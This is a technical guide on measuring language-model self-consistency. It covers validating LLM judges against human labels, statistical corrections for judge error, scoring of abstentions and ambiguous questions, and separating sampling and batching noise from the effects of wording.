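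|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 5,283 | 63 | 0 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 4,521 | 166 | 9 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 405 | 38 | 22 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 7,168 | 39 | 1 |

After weighting each row by its size, they estimate that the judge was wrong on 2.5% of the answers it accepted (95% interval 0.2 to 4.8%) and 5.5% of those it rejected (0.8 to 10.3%). The NLI model was much stricter and rejected many correct paraphrases. It still helped find the judge's mistakes, since the judge was wrong in more than half of the checked cases where it rejected an answer that the NLI model accepted.

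Each of these tasks differs somewhat from comparing a model's own short answers. Policy clauses are long and depend on exceptions stated elsewhere, while a reference answer is fixed. Short answers to related questions should be easier to interpret, but real conflicts among them may be much rarer.

Judging sentence pairs is closer to comparing two free-text answers. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) tested 13 recent models on sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. On pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the models' accuracy ranged from 59% for the smallest Qwen model to 94% for Gemma 4 31B.

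People often disagree about whether two statements contradict each other. In 275 pairs where "contradiction" was the most common label, only 62% of people chose it on average, and they were not unanimous on any pair. This is partly because people differ in how readily they imagine an explanation. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" seem to conflict until someone suggests that she buys it for her coworkers. Both can be true, so a consistency test should not count them as a violation.

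### When most reported conflicts are false

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead when real conflicts are rare. Suppose that 3% of answer pairs truly conflict. The judge flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and 5% of the harmless pairs (its false-alarm rate). It then reports

0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.027 + 0.0485 = 7.55%.

The reported rate is two and a half times the true one, and only 0.027 / 0.0755, or 36%, of the flags are real.

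The judge in *VersionRAG* would have a similar problem. The paper's results imply that the judge caught about 97% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of right ones. Those rates are good when over 40% of the answers are wrong, as in that paper. But if only 3% of pairs really conflicted, the same rates would mean that only about 42% of the judge's flags were correct.

If the tester knows the error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests recovers the true rate:

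corrected rate = (observed − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

Here this gives (0.0755 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.03, or 3%. In practice, the tester has to estimate both error rates from pairs that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate θ as

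[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

Here p is the observed rate in n test pairs, f is the false-alarm rate estimated from m₀ harmless pairs, and s is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ real conflicts. A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The table applies this to the example, with 200 labeled conflicts.

| Test pairs | Labeled harmless pairs | Margin around 3% |
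|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | ±4.6 points |
| 400 | 2,000 | ±3.2 points |
| 4,000 | 200 | ±3.6 points |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | ±1.5 points |

With 400 test pairs and a perfect judge, the margin would be 1.7 points. The imperfect judge raises it to 4.6 points, so the corrected result is compatible with no conflicts. Labeling more harmless pairs narrows the margin much more than labeling more conflicts, because θ² makes the last term tiny when conflicts are rare.

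For a small test, it is usually better to have a person read the pairs the judge flags. The judge would flag about 30 of the museum's 400 paraphrase pairs, and the person would find about 11 real conflicts among them. Dividing that count by the judge's 90% sensitivity corrects for the conflicts it missed. The margin of error is then about 1.8 percentage points, and the reader has real examples to examine.

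Comparing models adds another difficulty, because a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. Suppose two models both have a true conflict rate of 3%, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 5% on the first model's answers and 2% on the second's, which are written more clearly. The observed conflict rates are then 7.55% and 4.64%. Correcting the second model's rate with the first model's error rates gives −0.4%, so the second model would appear to have no conflicts.

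Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind when judges marked exam answers as right or wrong. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, the gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate was 0.18 on biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on those from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one case, applying the same correction to two models made the more accurate one look clearly worse. The audit in *VersionRAG* also points to uneven errors. It found nine wrongly accepted answers, all among the 30 acceptances checked for one system, and none among the 144 checked for the researchers' own systems.

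### Biases to look for in a judge

**Order.** Whether two answers conflict doesn't depend on which comes first, but a model judge may still change its verdict when they are swapped, just as models favor options in certain positions. The tester should run both orders and have a person review any pair whose verdict changes. Entailment has a direction, so its label may correctly change after a swap.

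A model that judges its own answers may miss contradictions because it has the same gaps in knowledge in both tasks. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that sometimes named the target of a cancer drug as KRAS G12C and sometimes as KRAS G12D, which are different mutations. If the model treats them as interchangeable when it answers, it may also do so when it judges. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data. A judge's poor result on a related model's answers also doesn't prove that the relationship caused it. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large had almost as large a drop on the Gemma answers as the Gemma judge did.

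A judge may assess whether two answers are true instead of whether they agree. "A swallow is a fish" and "A swallow has gills" are both false, but they can be true together. A judge that calls them contradictory because one is false is measuring accuracy rather than consistency. It may also accept two conflicting answers because each sounds plausible. The prompt should tell the judge to assume the first answer is true and decide whether the second could also be true. The judge still needs some background knowledge, such as the rule that no bird is a fish. Including the relevant rule in the prompt makes the verdict depend less on the judge's own background knowledge.

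### Validating a judge with human labels

1. Write a definition with at least three labels: same meaning, compatible but different, and contradictory. Add a few borderline examples, including a vague answer beside a precise one and a pair like Cassie's. Refusals need a separate label.
2. Collect answer pairs from every model in the comparison and from every relation type. Run the judge and a cheaper NLI model on all of them, then sample from each combination of verdicts. Take a larger share where the two disagree, and weight the results by the size of each combination, as Stuhlmann and colleagues did.
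3. Add known conflicts if the sample contains too few to estimate sensitivity. They should include subtle ones, because invented conflicts are often easier than real ones. On the local government policies, the judges' recall was 12 to 22 points lower for subtle contradictions than for obvious ones.
4. Have at least two people label each pair without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, and report how often they agree. In a related task, Chan and colleagues found that their judge agreed with each of two people almost as well as those people agreed with each other. Where the two people agreed, the judge matched them 82% of the time. A judge can't do much better than that against labels that people themselves dispute.
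5. Use some of the labeled pairs to improve the prompt and keep the rest for measuring the final error rates. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate than it is.
6. Calculate sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately for each model under test. If they differ clearly, don't share a correction between models. If the false-alarm rate is close to the sensitivity for any model, replace the judge, because the correction divides by the difference between them. At 60% sensitivity and 40% false alarms, for instance, it multiplies any error in the observed rate by five.
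7. Report the observed rate, the corrected rate and its margin of error, and publish the judge's name, version and prompt. Repeat the validation whenever any of these changes.

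## Handling abstentions and ambiguous questions

Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" when one user asks whether swallows spend the winter in Africa, but "I don't know" when another user rewords the question. The two answers neither agree nor contradict each other, so the tester has to decide how to count the pair.

### Replies without a plain answer

A yes/no score tends to merge five kinds of reply that mean different things.

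| Reply | Kind | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Statement of ignorance | Count it as an abstention, and check whether the model's other answers settle the question |
| "I can't help with that." | Policy refusal | Count it separately, since it says little about what the model treats as true |
| "I'm not sure, but probably yes." | Hedged answer | Compare it as an answer, and record the doubt |
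| Blank or garbled text | Unparseable output | Ask again, then report it as a technical failure |
| "That depends on the species." | Correct remark that there is no single answer | Repair the question, or accept the remark as an answer |

Researchers disagree most about how to treat hedged answers. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) count a reply as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) instructs its judge to treat "Most likely red" as an answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) never marks a hedged answer as correct.

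*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) puts "I am not sure but maybe ..." in the same category as "I don't know". It also labels whole questions rather than single replies, and counts a question as uncertain if no wording gets a correct answer and at least one gets an expression of uncertainty. A question can therefore count as uncertain when one reply is "I'm not sure" and nine are confident wrong answers, which may conflict with one another. A consistency test should code each reply separately.

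The choice of response categories can hide large differences between systems. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that answer questions from Korean policy reports, running each three times on 90 questions that the reports could answer and 10 that they couldn't. The simpler system refused all 10 unanswerable questions every time, but also refused 18 or 19 of the answerable ones. The more elaborate system never gave a clean refusal to an unanswerable question. It hedged on seven to nine of them, with responses that acknowledged the missing evidence and then offered related information. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions is therefore 70–90% if hedges count as abstentions, and zero if they count as answers.

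The method of detecting abstentions matters as much as the definition. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found abstentions in 20% of one experimental model's replies using a grader that judged the content of each reply, but in only 1% using a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. Phrase matching can also mistake an abstention for a garbled reply, so *REIN* (2026) uses a list of phrases instead of a single one.

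The safest approach is to record separately whether a reply gives an answer and whether it expresses doubt, so that others can regroup the results under a different definition of abstention. Hedged answers can still conflict, since "probably yes" and "probably no" can't both be right about the same statement, though "possibly yes" and "possibly no" can.

### How the rule changes the score

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 pairs of questions. The answers agree in 70 pairs and conflict in 10, and the model abstains at least once in each of the other 20.

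| What happens to the 20 pairs | Calculation | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tester drops them | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
| They count as consistent | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| They count as inconsistent | 30 / 100 | 30% |

The 10% and 30% figures are bounds on the inconsistency rate if the model had answered everything, since anywhere from none to all of the 20 pairs with abstentions could have conflicted. The 12.5% figure estimates that rate well only if those pairs would have conflicted as often as the others, which is unlikely if the model abstains mainly on hard questions. A tester should report both bounds and the abstention rate, as in "10% to 30% inconsistent, with abstentions in 20% of pairs". The bounds don't include sampling error. With 100 pairs, the 95% margins are about 6 points at the lower bound and 9 at the upper, so the full range is about 4% to 39%.

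A model can improve its score by abstaining on hard items. Suppose that when it answers everything, it contradicts itself on 4 of 80 easy pairs and 8 of 20 hard ones, a conflict rate of 12%. If it abstains on all the hard pairs, the rate falls to 5% if the tester drops them and to 4% if they count as consistent, although its answers are no better. The upper bound, which counts every abstention as a conflict, doubles to 24%, so the improvement may not be real. Comparing two models only on the pairs that both answered is fairer, but those pairs are probably easier than the rest.

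One option is to multiply the score by coverage, the share of questions answered, as *MKA* (2025) does for accuracy. In the example with 20 abstentions, 87.5% of the answered pairs agree, so the adjusted score is 0.875 × 0.8 = 70%, the same as if every abstention counted as a conflict. Another option is to fill in the missing answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, leaves refusals out of its main analysis and, as a check, replaces them with the most common answer to the same item. In a consistency test, this would make the model look more consistent than it is, because the replacement is always the answer it gives most often.

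Bounds are most useful when few results are missing. In one comparison, Khoeurn and colleagues lacked 5 of 600 grades, all for the more elaborate of the two systems. On a scale from 0 to 2, that system's average score was 0.137 points below the simpler system's when they gave the missing grades the lowest possible value, and 0.103 points below when they gave them the highest. The missing grades therefore couldn't reverse the order, although the difference was within the margin of error either way.

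It also helps to check whether a model abstains on the same questions each time. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested methods for detecting gaps in a model's knowledge. Let A₁ and A₂ be the sets of questions that the model answers on two occasions, and R₁ and R₂ the sets on which it abstains. They measure:

- decision consistency, the share of all questions that fall in both A₁ and A₂ or in both R₁ and R₂;
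- abstention overlap, |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|;
- answer agreement, the share of questions in both A₁ and A₂ that get the same answer.

In one test, the 2023 model Mistral-7B could abstain by choosing "none of the above". After the researchers shuffled the options, decision consistency was 93%, but abstention overlap was only 25% and answer agreement 57%. Decision consistency was high mainly because the model rarely abstained.

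### Whether abstentions show ignorance

Models often answer when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* covers 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or depend on personal opinion. Others lack necessary context or leave the user's intent unclear. In one example, the user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues left out most refusals made for policy or safety reasons.

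AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. All of these models are now old. The model used to identify abstentions was only 88% accurate on a hand-labeled sample, so small differences in the results mean little.

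Newer models can make the opposite mistake and abstain too often when the prompt gives them that option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems whose correct answer was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When they removed the option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, average accuracy on those problems was about 66%.

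The word used for the abstention option hardly mattered. Models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", and one response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect. In the Gemma family, the larger chat models abstained less. The models' explanations did not help, because they attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the problem being unanswerable.

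Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer most of these problems, but the evidence for "most" is weak because random guessing would get 50%. A model that knew the answers to 32% of the problems and guessed the rest would score 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. The models were therefore able to answer many of the problems they abstained on, but they may have been uncertain about the majority.

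The wording of the instructions can have an even larger effect. Moon told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their probability of being correct was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

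The user's tone can also affect how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence was neutral, the abstention rate of the model gpt-oss rose by 41 points if the user insisted on a claim. Some of that rise may come from the request to confirm the claim, because the scoring rule counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention.

A stable abstention rate can hide changes on individual items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) changed the position of the "unknown" option in a test of social bias. Overall abstention stayed between about 93% and 95%, but 7.8% of items switched between an answer and an abstention.

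A tester should therefore offer the same way to abstain in every question that tests a given constraint, and repeat part of the test without that option. The repeat also shows where the conflict rate falls between the bounds. If 5 of the 20 pairs conflict when the model has to answer, the overall rate with forced answers is 15%. The tester should report this figure separately, because forced answers include guesses.

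### When an abstention breaks a constraint

Suppose the chatbot answers "yes" to "Do swallows eat insects and drink in flight?" but "I don't know" to "Do swallows drink in flight?" Its first answer commits it to answering yes to the second question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes obligations to give an answer from obligations to avoid one. For example, a model that calls a proof incorrect must not offer that proof as its own solution, but it need not offer a different one. An abstention can break only an obligation to give an answer.

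Three-valued scoring applies this idea by recording each reply as yes, no or unknown. The tester then tries replacing the unknowns with yes or no:

1. If no replacement satisfies the constraint, the model's definite answers contradict each other.
2. If the constraint can hold only with one particular answer to a question that the model left unknown, the model has missed a consequence of its other answers.
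3. Otherwise, the abstention is allowed.

| Constraint | Model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A: yes; not A: unknown | Missed consequence (no) |
| Negation | A: unknown; not A: unknown | Allowed |
| If A, then B | A: yes; B: unknown | Missed consequence (yes) |
| If A, then B | A: unknown; B: no | Missed consequence (no) |
| If A, then B | A: unknown; B: yes | Allowed |
| Not both A and B | A: no; B: unknown | Allowed |
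| Exactly one of A and B | A: no; B: unknown | Missed consequence (yes) |
| Conjunction | A and B: yes; B: unknown | Missed consequence (yes) |

Missed consequences should be counted separately from contradictions, because the model has failed to draw a conclusion but has not denied it. Policy refusals don't belong in either count, because a model may decline to repeat something it treats as true.

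If "yes" means "certainly", a model that says yes to A and yes to B should also say yes to "A and B". If it means "probably", the model can consistently abstain on "A and B", because statements that are each likely can be unlikely to all be true, as in the preface paradox. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* notes that the reverse inference is still valid, since A and B are each probable if "A and B" is.

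Some researchers use tables devised by the logician Stephen Kleene to calculate the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025) uses his strong logic, which orders the values no, unknown, yes. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps yes and no but leaves unknown unchanged. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) describes his weak logic, in which one undefined part makes the whole statement undefined. If A is no and B is unknown, "A and B" is no in the strong logic and undefined in the weak one.

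The strong logic suits ignorance better, because one false part makes a conjunction false even if the other part is unknown. But if a model doesn't know whether swallows drink in flight, the strong tables give "unknown" for "Swallows either drink in flight or they don't", even though that sentence is certainly true. Replacing the unknowns with true and then with false avoids this mistake, because the sentence is true in both cases.

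Three-valued scoring can't detect a model that abstains too much, because answering "unknown" to both a statement and its negation counts as consistent. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 204 logic problems, asking about each conclusion and its negation. The models had to answer without written reasoning. On problems with a definite answer, GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "unknown" to the conclusion 41.5% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 72.6%. Even after being asked to reconsider, GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" to both the conclusion and its negation on 54% of all problems, though only about a third were undecidable. At least a fifth of its answer pairs were therefore consistent but wrong on both questions.

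*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) asks separately whether a model can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. Answering no to both suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, while answering yes to both is a conflict. Llama models answered yes to both for 52.9% of statements. The paper attributes such results to contradictory knowledge in the model, but a tendency to answer yes would produce the same pattern.

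### Ambiguous questions

Two different answers can both be right when a question has two readings. The answer to "When do swallows arrive?" is around April in Britain and around October in South Africa, so a model that gives each answer once has not contradicted itself.

Rewording a question to specify the intended reading, as in "In which month do barn swallows usually arrive in Britain?", removes the ambiguity and is the best choice for testing facts. The model may still pick the wrong reading. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tests separately whether models know the possible meanings of an ambiguous name and whether they apply the right one when the question indicates it.

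When a question is ambiguous, the tester can list the right answers for each reading and count a conflict only when two answers can't both be true under the same reading. The tester counts switches between readings separately. Bartsch (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, asked OpenAI models to continue number sequences that had more than one valid rule. The sequence 1, 2, 4, for example, could continue with 8 (doubling) or 7 (adding 1, 2, 3). Average consistency ranged from 67% to 82%, but a switch from 8 to 7 would show only that the model had chosen another rule.

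A single answer can also cover both readings. For example, "April in Britain, October in South Africa" agrees with either of the shorter answers. *ABISS* (2026) found similar cases in systems that turn requests into database queries. In one category of ambiguous request, 29.9% of the correct queries worked under either interpretation. The paper reports one set of scores that counts these queries as right and another that counts them as wrong.

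The tester can let the model ask for clarification, give a reply prepared in advance, such as "I mean in Britain", and compare the answers that follow. Counting the clarifying question itself as an answer is a mistake, which *Beyond Recall* (2026) found in its own scoring. If the model asks for clarification under one wording and guesses under another, the tester should record that difference even when the final answers match.

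Testers can also make a question unanswerable on purpose. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) does this to answerable problems by, for instance, deleting essential information or inserting an invented entity. The model should then abstain, so it fails if it responds to both versions in the same way.

A reply that corrects a false premise differs from an abstention because it makes a definite claim. For example, a model asked in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize might reply, "He won only one." If the model names a year when the question is reworded, the two replies conflict, and a tester who recorded the correction as an abstention would miss the conflict.

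## Separating inconsistency from sampling noise

Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" to "Do swallows spend the winter in Africa?" and "no" to "Is Africa where swallows go for the winter?" The answers conflict, but the chatbot might also have said "no" if asked the first question again. To find out whether the wording matters, a tester has to measure how often the chatbot contradicts itself when the wording stays the same.

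### Where variation comes from

The most familiar source of noise is random token sampling. If the model reasons before it answers, an early difference in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but some variation remains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch can affect the order in which the server adds the numbers for each request. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the same batch may give the same result every time, but users can't control which batch their request joins. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then change. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the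 random draw.

In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using 3,380 benchmark questions at temperature zero. Restarting the software changed the text of 24.56% of replies, the final answer in 3.01%, and whether the answer was correct in 1.38%. Sending the same requests in a different order raised these figures to 29.00%, 3.57% and 1.72%. Software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch brought all of them to zero and made Rane's system only about 4% slower. However, *LLM-42* (2026) reports that total output fell by 56% when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed such software, and suggests that this slowdown may be why few services use it.

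Outputs can also vary because servers often save calculations for text they have already processed and reuse them when the same text comes up again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time at temperature zero. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. For Qwen2.5-7B, switching reuse on changed what happened in 37.4% of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. A tester who repeats a question immediately may therefore see less variation than users whose requests arrive at different times.

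Noise can account for nearly all of an apparent effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) asked three commercial models the same multiple-choice questions twice in the same form, and also with the options reordered.

| Model | Answer changed on an identical repeat | Answer changed when the options moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

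Without the first column, a tester would have attributed every change in the second to the order of the options. Only Luna clearly changed its answers more often when the options moved. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), Jev's answers also varied substantially more across eight reorderings than across eight identical requests. A tester therefore has to measure the noise separately for each model.

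Rewording a question can also change a model's answers more often than sampling noise alone does. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, asked four models questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five repeats of each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeats.

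Finally, the model may change during the test. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) warns that drift between versions can look like noise, and Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, note that providers can update hosted models without notice. If a tester uses one wording on Monday and the other on Friday, an update in between could look like an effect of wording, and more repeats wouldn't remove that error. It is safer to mix the wordings in random order within one session, record the model's version, and repeat some of the first questions at the end.

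### How much disagreement to expect from noise

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a model answers "yes" to two phrasings of a question. If the tester asks each once, in separate conversations, the answers differ when the first is yes and the second is no, or the reverse. The probability of this is

D = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂.

Two answers to the first phrasing differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two answers to the second with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). The average of these is the disagreement to expect from noise:

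W = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂².

Subtracting W from D leaves

D − W = p₁² + p₂² − 2p₁p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)².

The excess disagreement is therefore the squared difference between the two "yes" rates. It is zero when the rates are equal, however noisy the answers are.

| "Yes" rates | Single answers differ | Expected from noise | Excess | More common answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 18% | 18% | 0% | Yes and yes |
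| 0.9 and 0.6 | 42% | 33% | 9% | Yes and yes |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 64% | Yes and no |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 50.02% | 49.98% | 0.04% | Yes and no |

In the first row, 18% of pairs conflict even though the wording has no effect. In the second, the wording does have an effect and 42% of pairs conflict, but noise still accounts for 33 of those 42 percentage points.

The same subtraction works on published results. Qwen-3 8B's excess on TruthfulQA was 17.2% − 6.6% = 10.6%. Since √0.106 ≈ 0.33, the chance of a correct answer differed between two wordings by about 33 percentage points (root mean square). This could reflect moderate differences on many questions or large differences on a few.

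For questions with more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities of each answer.

The tester must estimate the rates from a limited number of replies. Suppose the model says yes to the first phrasing 9 times out of 10 and to the second 6 times out of 10. Squaring the observed difference gives 0.3² = 9%, but this tends to overstate the excess, because chance makes observed rates differ even when the true rates are equal. Counting pairs of replies avoids this bias. Of the 100 pairs with one reply to each phrasing, 42 disagree (42%). Within the first phrasing, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree (20%), and within the second, 24 of 45 do (53.3%). The average within phrasings is 36.7%, so the estimated excess is 42% − 36.7% = 5.3%.

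Identical repeats are the right baseline for testing whether wording matters, but other claims need a different baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of answers, so the 14.9% figure is little evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. Similarly, a tester who wants to show that a model has trouble with negation should compare negated questions with paraphrases as well as with repeats.

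### Baselines for implication and negation

Sampling noise can also make a model's answers violate an implication even when its probabilities are coherent. Suppose a prompt describes an animal vaguely, and the model answers yes to "Is it a bird?" with probability 0.7 and to "Does it have wings?" with probability 0.8. These probabilities are consistent with the rule that birds have wings, because a model could answer yes to both questions 70% of the time, yes only to "wings" 10%, and no to both 20%, without ever breaking the rule. But if the tester asks the questions in separate conversations, the draws are independent, and the model answers yes to "bird" and no to "wings" 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the time.

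For this relation, the tester should check whether the model accepts the premise more often than the conclusion. If the acceptance rates were 0.8 for "bird" and 0.7 for "wings", independent draws would break the rule 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of the time. Even if the draws were not independent, at least 10% of pairs would break it, because the model accepts "bird" 10 percentage points more often than "wings".

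Negation needs no new formula. The tester reverses the answers to the negated question and treats the pair as two paraphrases.

### Dividing the variation into parts

The same idea extends to many wordings if we split the variance of a single answer into two parts. If p is the "yes" rate for a wording chosen at random, the average of p(1 − p) is the variance from sampling noise, and the variance of p is the variance from wording. For two wordings with rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the total variance is 0.1875, with 0.165 from noise and 0.0225 from wording.

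*Brittlebench* (2026) adds a third part for differences between questions. It ran each wording only once, so it couldn't separate sampling noise from the effect of wording, and it describes its estimate of that effect as an upper limit. Separating the two requires at least two replies to the same wording.

The share of variation due to noise depends on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeats of the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were and 34% of the variance in how many ideas they produced. In Huang's moral dilemmas, repeats explained little of the variation across question forms.

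Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models ten questions from a survey of cultural values. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the combined variation from random seeds and prompt changes was larger than the spread between models, which is what researchers want to measure. The measure is deliberately strict because it adds the two standard deviations, which gives a larger total than the usual method for independent sources. The prompts also varied in tone and in the kind of person the model had to play, so they differed more than ordinary paraphrases do. Even so, a single answer from one of these models would often be weak evidence of how that model differs from the others.

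### Potash's test of the law of total probability

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) applied a noise correction to probabilities from seven recent models. The test uses the law of total probability, the rule behind the earlier example of the cancelled match. Here, the model must infer from evidence in the prompt how likely each case is.

In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt includes their track records and states that careful sources are right more often than careless ones. The model has to estimate the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source, the Gazette, is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258, and the probability of closure is then 0.114. The correct probability that it is careless is 0.742, and the probability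 of closure is then 0.374. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The residual r is the difference between the direct answer and the value calculated from the other answers, measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If a model's direct answer was 0.40 but its other answers implied 0.307, r would be 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. Other items used fault-diagnosis logs, tables of counts and claims made of several parts. Some items gave every number, while others used only words such as "usually".

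To separate noise from persistent incoherence, Potash asked some items in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The residual for instance i in wording k is

r_ik = μ_i + e_ik,

where μ_i stays the same across wordings and e_ik is noise with variance σ². Potash estimates σ² from how much the residuals for the same instance vary across wordings. Averaging three residuals still leaves noise with variance σ²/3, so the persistent residual is

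√(average of r̄_i² − σ²/3),

where r̄_i is the instance's average over the three wordings. If the expression under the root is negative, the result is set to zero.

The table gives the results in log-odds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 (0.06–0.11) | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 (0.07–0.17) | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
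| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 (0.10–0.21) | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 (0.15–0.27) | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 (0.19–0.34) | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 (0.20–0.33) | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 (0.27–0.49) | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and similar noise, but very different persistent residuals. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging over wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's scatter around nonzero values, so it would remain incoherent however many times someone asked. Without the σ²/3 correction, the persistent residuals would look much closer, at about 0.33 for GLM and 0.40 for Gemini instead of 0.11 and 0.28.

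The difference between these two models is suggestive but not established, because their intervals overlap. The persistent residuals come from only 83 instances, based on 57 items. Some items supplied two instances that shared the same direct answer, but Potash resampled instances separately to calculate the intervals, so the intervals may be somewhat too narrow. The small sample also explains why Opus's interval extends slightly higher than GPT's, even though GPT has a detectable persistent residual and Opus doesn't.

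In the first two columns, a model's persistent residual can exceed its mean residual because the mean residual averages absolute values over 90 items, while the persistent residual is a root-mean-square, which gives large residuals more weight. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most items and far off on a few.

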